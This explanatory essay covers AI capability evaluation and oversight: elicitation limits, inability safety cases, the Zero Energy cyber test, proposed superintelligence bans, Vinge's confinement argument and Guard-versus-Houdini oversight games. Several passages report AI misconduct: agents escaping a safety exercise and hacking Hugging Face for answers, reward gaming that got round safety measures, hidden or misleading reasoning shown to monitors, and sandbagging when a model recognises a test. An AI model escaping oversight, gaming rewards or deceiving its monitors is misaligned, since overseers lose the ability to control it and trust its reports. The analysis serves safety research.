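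Even when an AI succeeds at a test, testers need to check which ability the success proves. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The theft proved that the agents could break into a technology company, but the stolen answers are no evidence that they could do the assignment.

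### What a hundred failures show

If a system fails all 100 tries at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is at most about 3%.

An upper bound of 3% on a system's success rate may not be reassuring. At that rate, the system would succeed about 30 times in a thousand further tries, and an attacker may need only one success. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

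These bounds assume that the tries are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that later users will give the system the same kind of task under the same conditions. If all 100 tries failed because the testers left out a tool that the system needed, they amount to little more than one observation. The 95% figure accounts only for chance, so it doesn't cover a mistake like this that affects every try.

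### How a test can miss an ability

A test can miss most of what a model can do if the model has weak tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. After a Google team built better software around the same model, in a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A larger first test would have measured the 5% more precisely but still missed this ability.

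Testers may also give a model too little computation. In the TASTE benchmark, Claude Fable 5 judged research proposals noticeably better at its highest effort setting than at low effort. Someone with a valuable goal might use far more computation on each attempt than any tester did.

The tasks may not cover the domain. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If tasks differ in ten respects and each has three settings, there are 59,049 combinations, and testers may have time for only a few hundred. Testers also can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model whose training data included genomes might notice biological threats that people had missed.

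A model can also learn skills during a task, from its instructions and the results it sees. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may therefore look safe in testing but learn the missing skills during a real attempt.

Finally, a system may recognise a test and behave differently, or do worse than it could. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reported more signs of such recognition than in the previous model, though a model can recognise a test without holding back.

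### Safety cases that rest on inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The simplest kind argues that the system is unable to cause the harm in question. If a model can't plan a cyberattack, people don't have to worry about whether it would try to or whether someone might ask it to. For many years this argument was enough for nearly every AI system, though usually nobody wrote it down.

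Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that tests could in principle support such a case where the risk is misuse. The testers would have to be better at drawing out dangerous abilities than the people who might misuse the model. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to train the model further. But a hostile government might have more money and expertise. If attackers stole the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), they would have the same access as the testers.

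They think the case is much weaker for a system that acts on its own. The testers have to be better than the system at finding out what it can do, and it may use abilities that no tester discovered. This would usually be true of a Power.

An inability case therefore needs at least five assumptions:

- The testers have thought of the main ways in which the system could do harm.
- Success on their tasks is a good guide to success on the real ones.
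- They draw out as much ability as any user could, or as the system could when acting alone.
- The system tried its best.
- Later training, better tools or more computing power won't add much.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions. Under its proposal, development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable dangers or if the developers can't adequately justify the assumptions. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system. How strict the proposal is depends almost entirely on what counts as adequate justification. If regulators demanded proof of the third assumption for systems that act on their own, the proposal would amount to a ban on highly capable agents, because nobody knows how to prove that assumption.

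A safety case may also have to cover the next model, which doesn't exist yet. Companies therefore look for precursors, which are less dangerous abilities that they expect to appear first. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks included a buffer between the warning sign and the dangerous ability. Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in training computation. If the dangerous ability needs ten times as much computation as its precursor, at least one test will fall between them. If it needs only twice as much, both may appear between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart add that a single improvement could produce both at once, in which case the company would get no warning however often it tested.

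Developers have since found it harder to argue that a model lacks a given ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. By August 2026 OpenAI was in the same position with cyberattacks.

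### When an upper bound is credible

Barnett and Thiergart say that tests cannot establish upper bounds, which is too strong if it means that nobody can be confident of any limit. Sometimes a system's design is enough to rule out an ability without testing. Deep Blue could output only chess moves, so it could not write a computer virus. General models can write text and code on any subject, so their design rules out much less, but testers can still leave a large margin for error. A model that can't follow a ten-line program is very unlikely to break into a bank, even with better prompts. The margin has to exceed the gains that better elicitation has brought in the past. Given the gains from Naptime, a score of 5% at exploiting software flaws does not leave such a margin.

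Failures are more informative when they form a pattern. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* recommends measuring the underlying ability as well as the percentage of tasks solved. For a maze-solving system, the measure could be the largest maze it can reliably solve. If it solves every maze 10 squares wide, half of those 20 squares wide and none 40 squares wide, it will probably fail at 80. This pattern is better evidence of the system's limits than a hundred failures at 80 alone, which might be due to a fault in the test.

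This method requires testers to know what makes a task hard for the system, and their own sense of difficulty may mislead them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, compares two OpenAI models on challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
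| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence of an upper bound than they appear, because the first three rows give little help in judging how far either model was from solving an elite challenge. The labels evidently don't track difficulty for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

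Further training, or fine-tuning, is another way to look for hidden ability. If a model still fails after developers have trained it specifically for a task, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that this can't work for superhuman abilities, because developers have no examples of superhuman work to train on. Their objection holds for training by imitation, but developers can also reward a model whenever a program confirms that its answer is right, which requires no example of the answer. This could reveal superhuman ability at proving theorems or breaking into test computers. It would help much less with strategy or persuasion, whose results are harder to score.

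Outside evaluators help because they have no product to sell and may think of attacks that the developer overlooked. If several teams with full access to a model all fail to get an ability out of it, their failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than one team's failure would be. The teams may still share blind spots, particularly if they use similar software and have only a few weeks.

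With all these precautions, testers can make a good case that a model is far below some threshold. The case weakens as the model approaches the threshold, which is when people most need to know. The precautions are also least useful where people can't set suitable tasks or recognise success, so testers could not use them to certify that a system was no better than people at anything that matters.

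### The UK's hardest test network

A result from December 2026 shows how quickly a record of AI failures can go out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into it unaided. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network and that the institute expected it to hold for some time.

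GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of a twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9 (2026) explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that the AI Security Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute has said that its simulated networks in general lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts. The successes therefore prove that the models can break into a well-designed but unguarded network,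 but not that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret on their own. Nobody had planted a route into the network, so there might not have been one, and then every model would have failed. The later successes showed that the task was possible, at least with the extra access, which made the earlier failures better evidence of a limit. That limit is still loose, because even a dozen failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 22%. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. At that price, an attacker whose model succeeded 22% of the time could expect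 to pay less than $800 for a break-in.

Other tests had given more warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the older model could complete 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and 19 of 197 challenges on real systems. The model had also found and exploited serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. In the Zero Energy results, the success rate went from zero to 100% between one model and the next, but this would have been less surprising to someone who had also read Irregular's results.

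### A legal ban on superintelligence

A government prohibiting superintelligence has to decide which systems count. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, has two definitions. According to the summary in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill has not become law.

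An earlier summary by the sponsors, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that people could easily modify to do so. An AI that equalled people at most work but rarely surpassed them would be superintelligent under the summary's definition but not under the other definition. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert, and the strongest models of late 2026 might pass one comparison and fail the other. Both thresholds are far below Bostrom's, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains.

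The words "easily be modified" bring elicitation into the law, because an official would have to judge what a system could do after easy modifications, as well as what it had already done. The second definition raises a different difficulty. Officials cannot wait for a system to disempower humanity before deciding that it could, so they would have to infer that ability from simulations and from the system's performance on parts of the task.

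The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's capacity to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify its own functions.

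Tests can provide evidence for a rule of this kind, because a model that displays a trait has at least that ability. An official who sees a model automate a research project has the necessary proof and doesn't have to compare the model with people at everything else. But the traits are a poor guide to superintelligence. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that existing models could hack into computers and automate research. On that description, the ban would already apply to the leading companies' models, none of which is a Power. Supporters might accept this in order to stop early, but the rule would then ban particular dangerous abilities rather than superintelligence, whatever its title.

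A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board, would make the decisions. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release. Until the department had staff and rules, the bill would pause work on advanced systems, which an official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Uncertainty would therefore count against the developer, at least at first. The criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, would have the same effect. According to Reason, they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who ignored strong signs of a forbidden trait might be guilty without knowing that the system had it.

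The threshold of 10^25 training operations is clear because officials can count operations without testing the system. But it measures only how much computing went into the system, and a better method could produce the same ability with less. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26, according to Congress Docket. The tenfold difference suggests that neither number marks a known level of ability.

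The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, relies more on continuing inspection. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see more than outsiders do, but their tests would miss the same things as anyone else's. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Liability doesn't depend on an earlier judgment of the model's intelligence, so it would still apply if the evaluators had missed something, though it would be little use after a disaster that nobody could pay for.

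### Company thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for particular abilities and avoid the question of general superintelligence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains one such threshold from the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

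This is much more precise than "most domains or tasks", but testers still have to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as well protected. Zero Energy was a simulation, so the successful break-ins there are relevant mainly to the second route. The AI Security Institute thought the break-ins supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

Almost four months before that result, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. The announcement followed several days of internal tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It treated the lack of a credible upper bound on Astra's ability as a reason for precautions. If it had waited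 for proof that the model was over the threshold, it would have spent those months testing and training a system of that ability under weaker security.

OpenAI made this decision about its own product, under a policy that it wrote and can change. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but the company chose the precautions and could decide when they were sufficient. The rule is also easier to trigger than to reverse. As models improve, there will be more abilities that developers cannot rule out, and the precautions will become more expensive. To relax them for a particular model, a company would have to show that the model lacked the ability, which requires the upper bound that it could not establish before.

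## What follows for oversight and for handing over decisions

Developers have to decide how to oversee a model even when they can't establish how capable it is. For this purpose, an AI is "sufficiently more intelligent" than its overseer if its lead is large enough that the overseer's checks stop working.

Suppose that one in a hundred of an AI's proposals is harmful, and that the overseer approves 95% of the harmless ones and 5% of the harmful ones. Only about one in 1,900 of the approved proposals is then harmful. Now suppose the AI is so much better at argument than the overseer that the overseer also approves 95% of the harmful ones. One in a hundred of the approved proposals is then harmful, so an approved proposal is no safer than an unreviewed one. The same AI might still be unable to get a false proof accepted by a program that checks every line.

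### Confining a much faster mind

Vinge argued in 1993 that keeping an AI locked up, an obvious safeguard, would not work. He was answering Drexler, who thought people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the captives could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

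At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and an eight-hour shift gives the prisoner more than 900 years to think. This speed gives the prisoner an advantage even if it is no cleverer than the masters.

Extra time is less useful than these figures suggest, because the prisoner learns about the outside world at the masters' pace. To find out how they react to a suggestion, it has to make the suggestion and wait, and a one-minute wait lasts almost two years for the prisoner. The masters might exchange a few hundred messages with it in a day, however fast it thinks. Many clever people have spent decades in prison without finding a way out. Unlike jailers, people who run a program can also stop it between questions, run it more slowly, or give each question to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions.

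The data link is harder to do without, because the masters keep the prisoner for the advice it sends. In Vinge's original paper, the prisoner escapes through that advice. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits the role of the advice and has the prisoner simply find "a way to escape". The masters could restrict the prisoner to yes-or-no answers. A hundred of those carry at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of ordinary computer text. That leaves little room for persuasion, but it is also too little to describe a new drug.

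Vinge expected competition to settle this trade-off in favor of unrestricted machines, because he thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able. He also thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. These predictions about companies and governments would be wrong if the main competitors accepted the same limits and could check that the others kept to them.

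Readers of the thought experiment also take the prisoner's goals for granted, because they imagine themselves in the house and would want to be free. An AI might not care about freedom for its own sake, but it may have a reason to get out if something outside would help with its task. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to an assignment.

Vinge's argument is good evidence against relying on confinement when people consult the system often and it has some reason to leave. It doesn't show that confinement always fails. Neither does the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which rules out only a perfect checker for every possible program.

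### Guards and Houdinis

Vinge's example has an enormous gap in speed, and he had no way to estimate how small a gap would be enough. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between language models. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems. In each game, one model, the Guard, acts as the overseer, and another, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating in each role.

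They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the relation to have three parts:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

- g is the model's general Elo rating, and E(g) is its rating in one role of one game.
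- g₁ is the least general ability that is any use in the game. Below it, the rating stays at E₁. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- α (alpha) is the number of game points that each extra general point brings between g₁ and g₂.
- g₂ is the level at which more ability stops helping, and the rating stays at E₂. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however much more intelligent one of them is.

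The slope α determines how a lead in general points translates into a lead in the game. A lead of 400 general points becomes 200 points in the game if α is 0.5, and 800 if α is 2. The researchers first tried the idea on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, in which the models wrote programs that played each other. The ratings were roughly flat for the weakest models, rose in the middle, and levelled off once models found the strategy.

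They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of more general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps Guards, hardly helps Houdinis | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find a hidden enemy | Helps both, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | Helps both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
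| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Helps Guards, hardly helps Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the judge adds almost nothing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

### Chains of overseers

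The percentages in the table account for help from a chain of overseers. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted in turn and oversees a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller makes each one easier for the overseer, but it also adds more steps that can fail.

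Suppose the target is 400 general points above the first Guard, and each general point is worth one game point in either role. Suppose also that the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the players are equally able. With a single step, the Houdini's lead cancels that advantage, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage and wins each step 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chain succeeds 56% of the time.

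Chains help more when the Guard's advantage is larger. If the gap and the advantage are both 800 points, using five steps instead of one raises the success rate from 50% to 88%. But if the game favours neither side, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting it in two reduces this to 6%. A chain can only build on an advantage that overseers already have over systems of their own level.

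Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for chains from the lines they had fitted to single games, without playing out any chains. They assumed that the lines continue without levelling off and that the steps are independent. But if the models in a chain have similar training, an overseer may miss exactly the kind of flaw that the previous one missed.

For Backdoor Code, the figure also goes well beyond the evidence. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. A Guard success rate of 10% must therefore come from extrapolating the lines to wider gaps than any observed. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

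### No single gap is enough for every task

The games suggest that the same lead in general ability can matter a great deal in one task and hardly at all in another. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. In Debate, it hardly helped the Houdinis, partly because each debater faces an opponent arguing the other side.

Wargames is the most surprising case because it has the lowest success rate even though the Houdinis' ratings barely depended on their general ability. According to the fitted lines, the same Guard would do almost as badly against a Houdini no more capable than itself. The Guard did badly because the game favoured the Houdini from the start, and making the Guard more capable would have helped more than making the Houdini less capable.

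There is therefore no number of points, and no IQ, at which an AI becomes "sufficiently" more intelligent than people. An overseer would have to ask how much the AI's lead helps it to defeat a particular check, and how much the check favours the overseer to begin with. Engels and colleagues similarly recommend designing oversight so that it favours the Guard at equal ability and so that extra intelligence helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

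The percentages are a poor guide to real oversight. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive in short games, and the Wargames were a story in which a model described what happened. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is related to intelligence but not the same.

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could estimate the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after a story that the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 5% risk of permanent loss of control, the cumulative risk would pass 50% with the 14th generation.

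But a game in which the Houdini always tries to win can estimate only the chance that oversight fails if the system tries to defeat it. The overall risk also depends on how likely the system is to try. A model that could deceive its overseer every time but would never try might be safer than one that tries every day and succeeds one time in ten.

### Restricting a system in case it is superior

Overseers who don't know the size of the gap have to weigh the risk of restricting a safe system and losing its benefits against the risk of using a system they can't control. Let B be the benefit of using a safe system, L the loss from a disaster, and p the probability that the system would cause one. Using it is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. If L is a thousand times B, p must be below about 0.1%. If L is ten times B, p can be as high as 9%.

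A hundred failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, so the lower figure would be hard to establish by testing alone. People who put L at a thousand times B will therefore usually want restrictions, while those who put it at ten times B may be content with the same test results. This explains some of the disagreement between people who have seen the same evidence. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the fears are exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

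Anthropic and OpenAI were facing this choice in late 2026. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

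OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that responsibility starts in training and covers how the company uses its own models. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and nobody knows how many employees share the view or exactly what happened in the tests. They are worth taking seriously, though, because people who work for an AI company have little to gain from saying its best product is too dangerous to sell. Mills also reported that no internal model had yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. If both reports are right, developers had trouble controlling models that were not yet superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, let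 alone Powers.

In its answer, Anthropic identifies a weakness in restricting only a model's release. Some staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse but do less about a model that acts on its own, since a company's internal network has computing power, the code for training new models and the model's own weights. A restriction aimed at that risk must also cover what the model may do inside the company.

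### Using only what people can check

Overseers can also let a system work on anything but act only on results that someone can verify. Drexler proposed this in outline, and its great attraction is that nobody has to know how intelligent the system is. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way before anyone understood it.

The policy works much less well outside mathematics because a test usually covers only part of what a result does. A program can pass every test its buyers thought of and still contain something they would have rejected, as in the Backdoor Code game. A new drug can cure a disease and cause another illness twenty years later. The only way to test a plan to reorganise an economy may be to carry it out.

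A strict version of this policy would therefore give up most of what people hope to gain from superintelligence. A looser version would allow results that people can test on a small scale and reverse if they go wrong, but it would work only if the harm appeared early and where people were looking.

### Working on what the system wants

If a system doesn't want to defeat its overseers, the size of its lead matters less. I. J. Good attached such a condition to his remark about the last invention, which was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule". In Vinge's paraphrase, each being should treat its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. Vinge thought this a wonderful idea, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that it was hard to say what the superior being would gain.

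Modern developers try to train models to have good goals, which raises the problem of measurement again. They see how a model behaves, and it may behave well because it shares their aims or because good behaviour earned rewards. Mills reports that more capable systems become better at gaming their rewards, which can include getting round safety measures when this raises the score. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. A sufficiently capable model with bad goals could pass any behavioural test its overseers could design. Examining a model's internal workings might help, if developers can learn to recognise goals there.

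Good goals might also not be enough to keep people in charge. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). People who accept an AI's advice because it has always been right are not controlling it, even if its goals are good. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much people value making their own decisions, even when an AI would make better ones.

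Work on goals is still valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing the gap. It also complements the other policies, since good training makes an AI less likely to seriously try to defeat its restrictions, and the restrictions limit the damage if the training goes wrong.

### Slowing down until measurement catches up

If the difficulty is that models improve faster than people can evaluate them, developers could improve them more slowly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should increase more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

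On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators who work inside the company. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. More generally, it would pace the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release.

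Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks safe AI is possible, its benefits are great, and authoritarian states must not build it first. But he does want to slow down, and Anthropic had taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

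A wait of 60 to 90 days would let evaluators run the tests they already have, but it may be too short for them to design new ones. They will need new ones if each new model makes the hardest tests obsolete, as GPT-6 Astra did with Zero Energy, and the Zero Energy network took five months to build. A fixed wait also does little unless someone can extend it when the results are bad, so the power to block is the more important part of the proposal.

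OpenAI's proposal would make the pace of AI development depend on a measurement. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) summarises the proposal as setting "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes, who writes about educational technology, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies can move each limit when they reach it, but too harsh if an independent body sets the limits.

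Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing limits on AI development partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model always gives a probability of one in eight to the piece that comes next, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

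Perplexity is easy to calculate, and calculating it does not require a human judge who understands the model's best work. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more capable through later training, better tools or more computing time per task without predicting text any better. No perplexity score corresponds to "twice as intelligent as people", either. A limit relative to people requires measuring the distance between the AI and people, which is what existing tests measure least reliably.

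Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen), especially a lab whose product is a single family of models, but that the many businesses making small custom models could not afford them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had proposed product liability instead of a system of approvals.

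Cost is a good objection to rules that apply to every model. Lawmakers could answer much of it by covering only the most capable systems, although safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Liability would spare small firms the cost of audits, but here, as in the SAFE AI Act, it is weak when a disaster is too large for anyone to pay for.

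Amodei's motives also concern people who want stricter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A company in the lead may well prefer that everyone slow down together, which is a reason to give the decision to someone else but doesn't affect whether slowing down would help.

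Only slowing down could reduce the uncertainty, and only if people use the time to improve their tests. The other policies make the uncertainty less dangerous. None of these policies requires proof that a system is superior, so they can all start before anyone has settled that question.

### Whether people should defer to a superior mind

If people instead knew that an AI's judgement was far better than theirs, it might seem foolish to keep overruling it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that we should defer to a future superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

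Bostrom uses the principle to discuss which values to give a superintelligence before it exists. He doubts that people now know enough about ethics to write down the right ones, so he suggests that they specify a process for working them out and leave the reasoning to the superintelligence. He does not recommend that people obey whatever superintelligence appears.

The principle is about an AI's beliefs, but people have access only to what the AI tells them, and it could lie even if its beliefs were nearly perfect. Even if it honestly described the consequences of a policy, people would still have to decide whether they wanted those consequences. To justify letting an AI decide because it knows best, people therefore also need evidence that it is honest and that it wants what they want, or at least what is good for them.

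People already have to decide when to trust minds that know more than they do. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice can't judge the subject directly. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give, including their replies to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
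- what people who assess experts think of them, including the qualifications they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Goldman allows that a novice who can't follow an argument may still learn from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first is more likely to be right. This is much weaker evidence when one debater is an AI with superhuman skill at arguing, because it could win whichever side it took.

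Agreement among experts is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence that he is right. Suppose a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced and each of ten experts is right 80% of the time. If all ten reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are about a million to one (4^10). If they are ten copies of a model that always give the same answer, the odds are only four to one. Different companies' models fall in between because they learn from much of the same text.

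Assessors have the same problem as other overseers once an AI is better than they are. An AI's interests are also harder to find out than a person's. A novice can ask who pays a scientist or which company profits from an AI's advice, but the AI might also have goals that nobody intended and that don't appear in any contract or account book.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can often check a prediction they could never have made. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look at the sky on the day. An AI could build an excellent record this way in weather forecasting, medicine or engineering. The record would be much less informative about decisions whose results take fifty years to appear. It could also mislead people about an AI with hidden goals, which might give excellent advice for years because it needed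 their trust.

### Better judgement and good aims

In 1996 Yudkowsky asserted that Powers would be ethical, but he withdrew the claim two years later. In a 2008 essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he explained that he had thought any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand what was right better than people could.

He later added an argument that he considered formal. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so people can ignore that case when making decisions. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. He concluded that people lose nothing by building a superintelligence as soon as possible.

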